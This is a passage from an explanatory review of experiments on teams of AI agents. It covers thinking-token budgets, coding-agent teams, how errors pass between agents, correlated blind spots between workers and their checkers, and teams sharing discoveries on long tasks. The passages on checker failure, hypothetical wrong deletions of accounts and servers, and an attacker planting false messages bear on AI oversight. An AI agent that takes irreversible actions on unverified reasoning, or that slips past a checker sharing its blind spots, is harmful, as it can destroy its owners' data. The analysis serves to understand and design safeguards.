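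The comparison covered five kinds of team. The sequential team had a planner, workers that each took one step and passed on the result, and an agent that wrote the final answer. A second kind split the question into subtasks that ran in parallel, and a third gave agents roles such as solver and sceptic. In the debate, two agents answered and criticised each other before a judge chose between their answers. In the ensemble, several agents answered separately and a judge picked the best answer, which is a form of best-of-*N*.

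The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the four models and two question sets.

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

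At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led the best team by three points. At 10,000 tokens, it still led the sequential team, which works most like it, by about four points. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers, Tran and Kiela found 124 questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the sequential team did. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to the answer but more often led it away from the question.

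With a limit of 10,000 tokens, three other teams nearly matched the single agent, but they used more tokens. The single agent usually stopped well below the limit. On FRAMES, Qwen3 used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens alone and 5,571 as an ensemble, and scored 26.3% both ways.

The comparison between debate and the ensemble is closer to a test of coordination. Debate led by 5.5 points at 1,000 tokens, but the two tied at 10,000. Dividing a small budget among separate agents may have left each with too few tokens to reason well, which would explain why the lead disappeared at the larger budget. Neither beat the single agent's average at either limit.

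Teams outperformed single agents under some conditions. At 100 tokens, almost no agent could reason usefully, and the team's extra calls helped. The token limit also did not hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its sequential team scored 65.4% on FRAMES against the single agent's 36.8%, but by Google's own count the team used 281 thinking tokens and the single agent used 84.

Debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue is stronger evidence for using several agents, since it scored 44.4% at 1,000 tokens against 41.3% for the single agent. Google counted fewer thinking tokens for debate than for the single agent, but debate's visible reasoning was about twice as long. The token counts are therefore too unreliable to show whether the agents gained from criticising each other or from thinking more.

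Tran and Kiela also damaged Qwen3's reasoning text before the model gave its answer. When they replaced 30% of the text with random tokens, the single agent scored 24.3% and the sequential team 21.7%. At 70%, the team scored 22.5% and the single agent 20.0%. This supports their prediction that teams catch up when a single agent uses its context badly enough. But when they added up to 30 irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead. Such sentences are closer than random tokens to what fills a real agent's context.

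### Reward and cost for teams of coding agents

Worker agents have little to discover when they answer questions without tools. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (October 2026), Samway, D'souza and colleagues tested teams on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The agents can read the program's documentation and run the original to see what it does. Hidden tests then compare the new program's behaviour with the original's and give it a score, or reward, between 0 and 1.

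In the setup names, P, I and V stand for planning, implementation and verification. "Solo PIV" is a single agent instructed to go through all three stages, while "Solo minimal" is a single agent given only the task. In "Team P", workers explore the original program and report to a lead agent, which then writes and checks all the code itself. In "Team PIV", the lead can use workers at every stage. A "blocking" lead waits for its workers, while an "async" lead keeps working as they run. Every agent in the table uses GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models in the study, except the workers in the last row, which use the much cheaper Luna.

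| Setup | Reward | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo minimal | 0.521 | $0.24 | 1.9 |
| Solo PIV | 0.577 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Team I, async | 0.593 | $0.84 | 4.2 |
| Team V, async | 0.591 | $1.15 | 5.4 |
| Team PIV, async | 0.632 | $2.55 | 7.6 |
| Team P, async | 0.636 | $1.24 | 5.1 |
| Team P, blocking, Luna workers | 0.601 | $0.40 | 3.7 |

The best team, Team P, earned an average reward of 0.64 at $1.24, against 0.58 at $0.38 for the stronger solo setup, Solo PIV. Samway and colleagues ran each setup three times, and the standard deviation of the average reward between runs was 0.003 for Team P and 0.006 for Solo PIV. The gap of 0.059 is therefore far larger than the run-to-run noise. The 95% intervals over programs, about 0.03 either side of each average, overlap slightly, but they mostly reflect differences in difficulty between programs, and both setups attempted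 the same ones.

The difference is real, but the team spent 3.3 times as much. Better instructions alone raised the solo agent's reward by 0.056 for 14 cents, and the team then added slightly more for another 86 cents. Comparing Team P with Solo minimal would have made both gains look like the effect of using a team.

Samway and colleagues did not run the best-of-*N* comparison, but their figures are enough for a rough estimate. The rewards from two Solo PIV runs on the same task differed by 0.066 on average, so always keeping the better run would raise the average reward by half of that, to 0.610. Three runs would cost $1.14, slightly less than the team, and always picking the best of them would score between 0.61 and 0.64. Real selection would be worse, though an agent could compare each candidate with the original program. At equal cost, coordination could add anywhere from about zero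 to six points. Three solo agents running at once would also finish in about half the team's time.

The team with Luna workers is better evidence for coordination. It cost two cents more than Solo PIV and scored 0.024 higher, a difference several times the run-to-run variation. The comparison holds spending roughly equal, but not token use, because Luna's tokens cost about a twentieth as much as Sol's. The gain may come from using a cheap model for exploration, which a single Sol agent cannot do.

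Planning workers helped because they gathered information. As the number of Luna planners rose from two to sixteen, their runs of the original program rose from 15 to 109, and the reward kept rising. Adding workers to write or check code stopped helping beyond four. Reports to the lead were useful, but letting agents message one another while they worked made no clear difference to Sol teams and lowered Luna teams' scores by 7.1 points.

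The result also depends on the model and the task. Teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cost about twice as much as a single Haiku agent and did no better. On Commit0-Lite, a smaller test that supplies an outline of the code, planning workers no longer had an advantage. A Google-led study of agent scaling also found that the effect of using a team varied with the task.

### What this means for testing models

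These results bear on the capability claim, that coordination lets a system do things one model cannot. On short tasks with a fixed budget, testing a single model shows most of what a team can do, if the tester gives the model good instructions and several attempts. A single run without instructions shows less. On ProgramBench, such a run would have scored 0.52, while a team of the same model could reach 0.64, and the instructions accounted for about half of that gap.

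An attacker can also spend more than the tester did. A model that fails at 40 cents may succeed at $40, with or without a team, so safety tests should measure how performance changes with spending. None of these experiments involved an attack, and most used tasks that one agent can finish in minutes. The case for teams is stronger on long tasks, where one agent's discovery can save the others work.

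## How errors pass between agents, and which arrangements contain them

Agents can pass on mistakes in the same way they pass on discoveries. In the shop example, the tax agent assumed that prices arrived in dollars and passed on a price a hundred times too high. Nothing in the number itself showed that it was wrong. How far a mistake like this spreads depends on whether any agent checks it against something else before acting on it.

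### Ten agents and a checker

Suppose ten agents each do one part of a job, each gets its part wrong 5% of the time, and the result fails if any part is wrong. If the errors are independent, all ten parts are right about 60% of the time. The job therefore fails about 40% of the time, roughly 8 times as often as a single agent gets its part wrong. The formula is the one given earlier for best-of-*N*, where one success is enough, but here *p* is the chance of an error and *n* is the number of agents.

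Now add a central checker that catches a share *d* of the errors. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, replaces *p* with the rate at which errors get past the checker, so the failure rate becomes

$$F_{\text{checked}} = 1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n.$$

If the checker catches 70% of errors, each part goes wrong undetected 1.5% of the time. The job then fails 14% of the time, about 2.8 times as often as one agent fails on one part.

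The factor of 8 compares a ten-part job with a one-part job, not a team with a single agent. A single agent that did all ten parts with the same 5% error rate on each would also fail 40% of the time, so the error amplification, which compares a team with a single agent on the same task, would be exactly 1. A team changes the risk only if it changes the error rates. Short contexts can lower them, as in Anchan and Sen's ledger task, while information lost in messages can raise them. If working apart raised each agent's error rate from 5% to 7%, the job would fail 52% of the time, an amplification of about 1.3. A developer can also add a checker to a single agent's work.

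### What shared blind spots do to the checker

These calculations assume that the agents' errors are independent. That is doubtful for copies of one model, because agents that tend to make the same choices can also make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, the ten agents are either all correct or all wrong. The job then fails only 5% of the time, but every failure contains ten mistakes, and the agents' agreement is no evidence that they are correct.

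Correlation between a worker and its checker does more damage. Let *p* be the chance that the worker gets a part wrong, and *q* the chance that the checker would overlook a mistake in that part. By Banu's formula, the chance that a mistake occurs and gets through is

$$pq+\rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)},$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the two events. With *p* at 5% and *q* at 30%, a correlation of zero gives the same 1.5% as before. A correlation of 0.2 gives 3.5%, and the ten-part job fails 30% of the time instead of 14%. At 0.35, the highest value possible with these rates, the checker overlooks every mistake the workers make, and the failure rate returns to 40%.

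The checker can therefore perform much better in a test than in use. At a correlation of 0.2, it would catch 70% of mistakes that a tester planted at random but only 30% of those the workers made.

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. Banu cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs substantially more often than independence would predict. Copies of one model should be even more likely to fail together. But Banu gives no measured value of *ρ* for language models, so the calculation shows how correlation could affect a system, but not how much it affects current ones.

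Two agents can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. Suppose the shop's lookup agent wrongly reports that a customer's account is a duplicate. A second agent proposes deleting the account, and a checker reads the same report and approves. Using a different model as the checker might not help, because the report gives it no reason to object, but looking up the original record would. Banu likewise favours checks based on tools or fixed rules, which may not fail in the same way as a language model.

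### The Google-led comparison of arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how the arrangement of a team affects its results. The researchers, from Google and MIT, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools and prompts in each of five arrangements:

- A single agent worked alone.
- In the independent arrangement, three agents worked without exchanging messages, and a final step merged their outputs.
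- In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator directed three agents for up to five rounds and checked their work.
- In the decentralised arrangement, three agents debated for three rounds.
- The hybrid arrangement had an orchestrator but also let the workers message one another.

The first version of the study used four benchmarks. Finance-Agent has questions for an entry-level financial analyst, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers agents must piece together from several websites. WorkBench covers office tasks such as managing email and calendars, and in PlanCraft agents craft items in Minecraft. The table shows the average percentage of tasks that four of the arrangements completed.

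| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 32 | 21 | 32 | 35 |
| WorkBench | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| PlanCraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Teams gained most on the financial questions, where centralised coordination raised the success rate from about 35% to about 63%, a relative increase of 81%. Those questions divide easily, since one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. But agents that never exchanged a message reached 55%, so about 20 of the 28 percentage points came without coordination.

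In PlanCraft, by contrast, each crafting step changes the materials available for the next. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. But in Li and colleagues' Minecraft test with a newer model, agents working in parallel without messaging each other beat the single agent.

The difference may partly come from how the outputs were combined. Kim and colleagues merged the independent agents' work without checking it, so a wrong answer could displace a right one. This makes their independent arrangement a weaker baseline than best-of-*N*. A centralised team that beats it may do so because of checking and selection rather than communication between the agents.

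Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement had the same budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But single agents and centralised teams succeeded almost equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), and single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, which is possible only if the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, some of the teams' gain on financial questions came from using more tokens, and their losses on PlanCraft are worse than the scores alone suggest.

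### The factors of 17.2 and 4.4

The study's best-known figures are for error amplification, which its first version defines as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. That version gives a factor of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. It attributes the low figure for centralised teams to the orchestrator catching errors before they reach the result.

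The figures cannot be ratios of task failure rates. A team could fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent only if the single agent failed less than 6% of the time. Single agents failed on 37% of tasks even on WorkBench, their best benchmark, so no team could have failed even three times as often. On average, independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of 1.18.

In the latest version, Kim and colleagues say they estimated the same factors from the text of the agents' working records. They add a separate measure for whole tasks, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The larger factors may still partly reflect how often mistakes appear during a task, but a developer should not expect independent agents to fail 17 times as often.

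Banu cites the figures 17.2 and 4.4 as consistent with the checker formula but warns against putting them into it. The formula caps amplification at the number of agents, which was three in most of these teams, so the figures measure something other than the formula's amplification.

Another measurement in the study gives better evidence that checking reduces errors. Teams whose agents could check one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more.

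### What survives in the latest version

The latest version adds two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts success from the model, the task and the arrangement, then tested it on results left out of the fitting. A fit of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 no better than guessing the average.

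The *p*-values in the table show how often chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong as the one observed. Results on the same benchmark tend to be similar, so the last column uses a stricter test that accounts for this.

| | First version | Latest version | Latest, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 on four benchmarks | 260 on six benchmarks | |
| Fit on left-out results | 0.513 | 0.373 | |
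| Amplified errors hurt more when a task has many tools | *p* = 0.007 | *p* = 0.332 | |
| Inefficient teams suffer more when a task has many tools | *p* < 0.001 | *p* = 0.002 | *p* = 0.205 |
| Adding agents helps less when a single agent does well | *p* < 0.001 | *p* = 0.004 | *p* = 0.105 |

The formula now explains just over a third of the variation, down from about half. The coefficient for error amplification alone is not statistically distinguishable from zero (*p* = 0.658). The interaction between amplification and the single agent's score passes the stricter test (*p* = 0.030), so amplification may matter more where a single agent already does well. But each arrangement has one amplification factor for all six benchmarks, so the analysis can't easily separate the effect of errors from other differences between the arrangements.

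The claim that coordination stops helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time is better supported, though not as well as Kim and colleagues suggest in the latest version. It is plausible, because when a single agent already solves 90% of tasks, a team has little to gain and just as many chances to lose information. Kim and colleagues call it their most robust finding because the effect of the single agent's score passes the stricter test. But that effect mainly reflects whether teams also do well where single agents do well. The 45% threshold depends on the interaction in the last row of the table, which does not pass the stricter test.

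Results on the two new benchmarks support the threshold more directly. At least one kind of team beat the single agent in all nine combinations of model and benchmark where the single agent solved less than 45% of tasks, but in only one of the nine where it solved 45% or more. Each score comes from 20 tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points, and the teams had four chances to beat each single-agent score. Luck could therefore explain many of the gains below 45%, but teams rarely won above 45% even with four chances.

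The gains below the threshold are also weaker evidence for coordination than for using several agents, because in four of the nine cases the best team was the independent one, whose members exchanged no messages. The threshold does not always hold, because decentralised teams gained three points on WorkBench, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time.

In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Google's summary of the paper's first version, Kim and Liu (2026) say the formula finds the best arrangement for 87% of "unseen tasks". The latest version makes clear that this figure applies to results that were left out of the fitting but came from the same benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues tried the formula on three newer models, it predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three, but other arrangements did better each time. Developers can rely on the broad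 difference between separable and sequential tasks, but still need to test their own system before choosing an arrangement.

### The kinds of mistakes teams make

Cemri and colleagues' 2025 Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts failures by what went wrong, with 14 types in three groups. Specification failures come from poor instructions or badly designed roles. Inter-agent misalignment occurs when agents misunderstand, ignore or contradict one another. Verification failures occur when nobody checks the result properly. For example, the shop's owner might forget to say which unit to use for prices, two agents might choose different units, and a reviewer might approve the program without making a test purchase.

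The people who applied the labels agreed closely. Kim and colleagues cite a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agree 94% of the time. People can therefore apply the categories consistently, but a failure may still have more than one cause. In the shop example, a clearer instruction, a message between the agents or a better check would each have prevented the mistake.

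Only failures in the misalignment group require more than one agent. A single agent can also receive poor instructions or skip a check, so counting failures in teams does not show how many the team caused. That requires a comparison with single agents. Kim and colleagues made one using their own four error categories, which build on MAST. The table gives each category's error rate as a percentage.

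| Kind of error | Baseline | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself or its premises | 12.3–18.7 | 16.8 | 9.1 | 11.5 | not given |
| Calculation errors that build up | 20.9–24.1 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 26.4 |
| Forgetting earlier information | 15.8–25.2 | 24.1 | 8.3 | 11.2 | not given |
| Failures of coordination | none | 0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 12.4 |

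An orchestrator introduced a new kind of error at a rate of 1.8%, but it cut the rate of forgotten information to 8.3%, about half the lowest baseline rate. The hybrid arrangement had far more coordination failures, and its rounding errors spread between agents, so more routes for messages did not improve checking. This is probably because an orchestrator sees all the results together, while workers who message one another directly can act on a wrong figure before anyone compares it with the rest.

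These rates come mostly from models released in 2025. OpenAI has since trained models to work with other agents, which may have reduced misunderstandings between them. That training wouldn't necessarily remove shared blind spots, because agents that communicate perfectly can still make the same mistake.

Mixing models, an obvious remedy, brought little benefit in the 13 mixed teams that Kim and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 points below teams made up only of the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. Most of the mixed teams paired a strong model with a weaker one from the same company, so the results are better evidence of how using a weaker model affects performance than of whether equally capable models from different companies would catch each other's mistakes.

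### Reliability problems and actions nobody can undo

Most of these faults also occur in ordinary distributed software, where programs on different machines lose messages, act on old data and overwrite one another's work. The remedies are similar too. AutoSwarm's conditions for accepting a unit of work and Cursor's shared design documents apply familiar engineering methods to agents. This supports the view that multi-agent errors are a matter of engineering practice.

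If someone can test the result and start again, errors mainly waste time and money. The ten-part job that fails 40% of the time needs about 1.7 attempts on average, and about 1.2 with the checker. But if the job ends by deleting a company's only copy of its records, starting again can't undo the damage from the first failure. The same error rate then becomes a safety problem, even if every agent is trying to do what its owner wants. An attacker can also exploit the same weaknesses by planting a false message.

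Banu proposes that an agent's own earlier reasoning should never be enough to authorise an irreversible action. The framework would require a tool result or explicit approval from an authenticated user. In the duplicate-account example, it could block the deletion until a database search had found two records for the same customer. This rule also protects against a single agent's mistakes, but a team needs it more because a later agent may be unable to tell that a confident statement began as another agent's guess.

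Shared blind spots also make large accidents more likely. Suppose ten copies of an agent each decide whether to delete a different old server, and each makes a wrong deletion 5% of the time. On average, they make one wrong deletion for every two batches of ten decisions, whether or not their errors are related. If the errors are independent, three or more deletions are wrong in about 1% of batches. If the errors all come from a shared blind spot, all ten deletions are wrong in 5% of batches. A company with enough spare servers to survive two wrong deletions would be well protected against independent errors but not against shared ones.

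A single agent working through the ten servers could have the same blind spot, but someone might notice its first wrong deletion before it reached the tenth server. That chance is lost when ten copies work at once. This is a form of the scale claim, since one agent could do the same damage more slowly. Testing one agent on one server would measure the 5% error rate correctly but would not show how many servers the company could lose at once.

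## Teams that share discoveries on long tasks

Ten copies of an agent can also benefit from working at the same time if one of them finds something useful while the others still have hours left to use it. The short question-and-answer tests gave the copies little chance to do this. In the autumn of 2026, several research groups tested teams on tasks that take hours or days. Most of these tasks come with a program that scores every attempt.

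### Ten teams of ten against 100 separate agents

Wang and colleagues used 12 tasks from fields such as geophysics, mathematics and the design of GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. Every agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Each worked in its own copy of the task for 12 hours, or six on the one exploit-development task. The teams were flat, and each had a shared forum that its members could ignore. The software attached each agent's current best score to its posts, so readers could see whose approach was working.

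A team's score is the best result any member achieves. To compare teams with separate agents, Wang and colleagues collected about 100 solo runs per task and averaged the best scores from every possible group of ten. For example, if three runs scored 40, 50 and 60, the expected best of two would be the average of 50, 60 and 60, or about 57.

The table gives the average score of one agent and of one team, and the expected best score among larger numbers of agents or teams. The scales differ between tasks, but a higher score is always better.

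| Task | One agent | Best of 10 agents | One team of 10 | Best of 100 agents | Best of 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity survey analysis | 9.5 | 21.0 | 22.3 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Groundwater pollution source | 49.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Graph node classification | 52.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Ad placement | 62.0 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 77.8 |
| Formal proof | 3.5 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
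| Load balancing | 0.566 | 0.720 | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.820 |
| Active learning | 0.451 | 0.520 | 0.530 | 0.560 | 0.550 |
| Exploit development | 3.75 | 4.98 | 5.40 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| GPU kernel, attention layer | 7.27 | 11.21 | 13.12 | 11.83 | 16.54 |
| GPU kernel, text decoding | 0.724 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| GPU kernel, image network | 3.58 | 5.65 | 6.74 | 6.29 | 8.33 |
| Beam design | 7.81 | 11.06 | 11.60 | 11.50 | 11.70 |

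With 100 agents on each side, the teams' lead averages 27% across the 12 tasks. Without the formal proof, where the teams' score was almost three times as high, the average lead is 12%. Each task had only ten or eleven teams, so the last column depends heavily on one very good run per task.

The teams and the groups of separate agents had the same number of agents and the same hours, but team members used between 1.0 and 2.2 times as many tokens, depending on the task. Some of the smaller gains may therefore come from extra thinking.

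### How much of the gain comes from sharing

In graph node classification, agents write a program that sorts the items in a network into categories. One agent scores 52.1 on average, the best of ten separate agents scores 69.1, and a team of ten agents that share discoveries scores 79.0. Of the team's 27-point gain over a single agent, about 17 points come from having more attempts and about 10 from sharing.

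The split between the gain from more attempts and the gain from sharing varies widely between tasks. On the formal proof, more attempts add about 9 points and sharing adds 11. On the groundwater task, an average team scores 3 points less than the best of ten separate agents. Sharing also lowers the score on the text-decoding kernel, where almost every attempt fails and the agents have little to share. One team of ten beats the best of ten separate agents on 8 of the 12 tasks.

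Giving one agent more time did not replace sharing. On graph node classification, the average agent scored 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Sharing did not help teams of two, which scored 57.4 after six hours with a forum, while the better of two separate agents scored 57.6.

### Why small teams beat one large team

Wang and colleagues explain their results with a formula for the best score that a budget of *B* agents can reach when they work in teams of *k*:

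$$\text{expected best}\approx\mu_k+\sigma_k\sqrt{2\ln(B/k)}.$$

The first term, *μ*ₖ, is the average score of a team of that size. The second is the gain from keeping only the best team. It depends on *σ*ₖ, the standard deviation of the teams' scores, because if every team scored the same, the best would be no better than the average. *B*/*k* is the number of teams, and the square root estimates how many standard deviations the best team's score is above the average.

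The square root grows very slowly. It somewhat overestimates the bonus for small numbers of teams, so Wang and colleagues use exact values for their predictions. These are 1.54 standard deviations for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of 100. Grouping 100 agents into ten teams therefore reduces the bonus by about one standard deviation, and it helps if teamwork raises the average by more than that.

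On graph node classification, sharing discoveries in teams of ten raises the average score from 52.1 to 79.0, which is 2.3 times the standard deviation among separate agents. If scores are normally distributed, the predicted best score among 100 separate agents is 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51, or 81.7, and the measured best is 81.5. For ten teams of ten, the predicted best is 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54, or 92.1, and the measured best is 95.1.

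If all 100 agents join one team, *B*/*k* is 1, its logarithm is zero and the bonus disappears. The large team can then win only if its average is much higher than a small team's. Wang and colleagues tried this on four tasks, and ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 on all of them, by 8% to 30%. On the gravity task, the team of 100 scored 27.5, less than the best of 100 separate agents.

The forum posts suggest why a larger team would have a lower average, which the formula doesn't explain. In one groundwater run with nine agents, after one agent found a new best solution, six of the other eight resubmitted it within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Copying spreads a good solution quickly but also stops agents from looking for a better one. The evidence on large teams is limited, however, because Wang and colleagues ran teams of 100 only once or twice per task.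 Their forum's index also showed those agents only the newest titles and unread posts, so a better forum might have helped.

The formula correctly predicts whether teams or separate agents win on 9 of the 12 tasks. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and its worst errors occur on tasks where that assumption fails. In ad placement, a few failed runs lower the separate agents' average and inflate the standard deviation. The formula then predicts that the best of 100 agents will score 107 on a scale that stops at 100, but the measured value is 77. It therefore predicts that teams will do 28% worse than separate agents, but they did slightly better. On the attention-layer kernel, separate agents' scores cluster just below a ceiling of 12. The formula doesn't account for that ceiling and predicts a 1% lead for the teams, but the measured lead was 40%.

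These errors mostly make the separate agents look better than they are, so they do not weaken the case for teams. But the formula needs a measured average and standard deviation for each team size, so a developer can't use it to predict how an untested team size would perform.

### How a discovery travels through a team

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, offer a simple account of why sharing can beat extra attempts. Their paper, published on 17 September by researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, considers a task that needs several improvements in sequence. If *X*ᵢⱼ is the time agent *i* needs for step *j*, the finishing times are

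$$T_{\text{separate}}=\min_i\sum_j X_{ij},\qquad T_{\text{team}}=\sum_j\min_i X_{ij}.$$

Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first step of a task and five for the second, while another needs five hours for the first step and one for the second. Each takes six hours alone. If they share results, the first agent can do step one and the second can do step two, so they finish in two hours.

The advantage of sharing grows quickly with the number of steps. If a task has ten steps that each take an agent an hour on average, with a constant chance of success at every moment, as Park and colleagues assume, the chance that at least one of five agents working separately finishes within four hours is about 4%. If the five share every step, the chance is over 99%. But if copying makes them search like only two independent agents, it falls to about 28%. The calculation assumes that sharing takes no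 time or effort and that agents can always tell whether a step was an improvement.

Park and colleagues observed agents building on one another's ideas in a packing puzzle, where agents write a program that fits irregular shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent proposed placing each shape where it would touch the most others, but its version was slow and barely raised the score. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the first one's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every rotation of each shape. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls. This team of three scored 0.945. The best of 60 separate agents scored 0.883, and the best published score was 0.894, which another group had also achieved with a team of agents. The comparison between teams and separate agents is fair because the 20 teams also had 60 agents in total, but it covers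 only the best run on each side.

In a longer test, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to build the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best of four agents working separately reached 3,160 and the best known human solution takes 2,461. The team was behind for about the first hour.

The largest reported gain comes from physics. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied exotic electronic states that exist only at very low temperatures because the energy gap that keeps them stable is small. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 adjusted the 756 numbers that describe a theoretical material, and a simulation measured the gap. On the first of two starting materials, the best swarm enlarged the gap by a factor of 10.8, while six isolated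 agents enlarged it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2. On the second, the best swarm reached a factor of 16.3, while three of six isolated agents found nothing valid and the best of the others reached 11.5.

Zhang and colleagues traced the discoveries in one swarm of 18 agents. One agent enlarged the gap by a factor of 1.3, and another raised the factor to 2.4. A third combined useful settings that six agents had found and, after more searching, reached 10.6. The large gains required changing two kinds of settings together. The swarm changed both in 45% of its trials, compared with fewer than 1% for the isolated agents.

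Those trials are better evidence for coordination than the headline factors, which come from a comparison that does not match the number of agents. Swarms had up to 48 members, and Zhang and colleagues report the best ones. They point out that each swarm member used fewer tokens than an isolated agent, but 18 members may still have used more in total than six isolated agents. On the second material, where isolated results ranged from failure to 11.5, another dozen isolated attempts might have closed much of the gap. Luck is a less plausible explanation on the first, where no isolated agent got past 3.2. The swarm also tried 38 search strategies in its first two hours, while two isolated agents tried six. That is about two strategies per swarm member and three per isolated agent, so it does not indicate greater variety.

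### When a coordinator helps

The successful teams in these experiments had no manager. Wang and colleagues also tested teams in which one agent assigned all the work and the other nine reported only to it. On the three tasks with usable results, these managed teams did worse than both forum teams and separate agents. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while forum teams averaged 76.5. Workers had to wait for their next assignment, and they heard about a discovery only if the manager passed it on.

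Agents seldom became leaders without being appointed. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout in only 5 of 707 forum runs. Wang and colleagues examined one of these five closely and found that the leader kept a teammate mostly idle for about 50 minutes. The team finished fourth out of ten.

A manager had little to contribute here because every agent could improve a complete solution by itself. Cursor's agents, though, needed planners because the parts of a database program have to fit together. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, studied the same need for parts to fit together, using robots that must cross a grid without colliding. Three agents, all running on the model GPT-OSS-120B, each planned routes for three robots. A coordinating program checked every proposal against the whole plan and accepted the best one. It also sent each agent the details of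 any collisions between its robots and another agent's, including the other robot's route.

The team found collision-free plans in all 40 runs on two maps. The table shows the gap between the final plans' scores and the best possible score. A plan's score is the sum of the robots' travel times, plus 100 for each collision.

| | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that plans all nine robots | 12.0 | 19.5 |
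| Three such agents in parallel | 18.9 | 21.6 |
| Team of three | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Team without information about the others' robots | 313.1 | 181.4 |

A few bad runs inflated the single agents' averages on the second map, but the team also had the better median there. When agents had no information about the other agents' robots, only 2 of 20 runs ended without a collision. In most of the other 18 runs, each agent had found the best routes for its own robots and had no reason to change them.

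Ilin and Richtárik also prove that, under certain conditions, such a team closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance in each round until it nears a floor. The floor depends on how good each agent's information is about how its changes affect the others' parts, and agents cannot remove it by working privately for longer. The proof does not cover cases where only a joint change by several agents would help.

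After each round, the parallel agents in this test all continued from the best plan any of them had found. Both sides therefore shared progress, and the team's lead comes from dividing the robots and reporting conflicts. The parallel agents were faster, at least until Ilin and Richtárik let the coordinator accept several compatible proposals at once, which cut the team's search time by about 30%. The coordinator checks and merges finished proposals, which takes almost no time, and unlike the manager in the forum experiment, it never tells an agent what to try.

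### Pooling information and searching

In the forum experiments, any agent could in principle have found the whole solution. Sometimes, however, each agent holds a piece of information that the others lack. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, compare the two situations. If *N* agents hold one piece each, and each message gets through and is recorded correctly with probability *q*, the chance that a given agent ends up with everything is

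$$q^{N-1}.$$

If the agents are instead searching for something that each can find alone with probability *p*, the best-of-*N* formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, applies. The table uses 90% for *q* and 20% for *p*.

| | 4 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling: a given agent receives everything | 73% | 21% |
| Searching: at least one agent succeeds | 59% | 97% |

Adding agents makes searching easier but pooling harder. With 16 agents, each message would have to succeed about 98% of the time to keep the 73% chance. The team's chance of pooling successfully is somewhat higher than the figure in the table, because any member may be the one that receives everything. But it is at most *N* times the figure for one agent, a limit of about 8% for 16 agents when *q* is 70%.

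Jha and colleagues trained agents for both situations by trial and error. In the pooling task, each agent receives a secret number, and the team succeeds if any member submits the full list in order. In the searching task, agents explore copies of the same maze until one finds the exit. Agents decide for themselves when to send and read messages. After each attempt, every member receives the same reward,

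$$R=S\,(1-0.25\,u),$$

where *S* is 1 if the team succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *u* is the share of its token allowance that it used. A team that succeeds with half its tokens earns 0.875.
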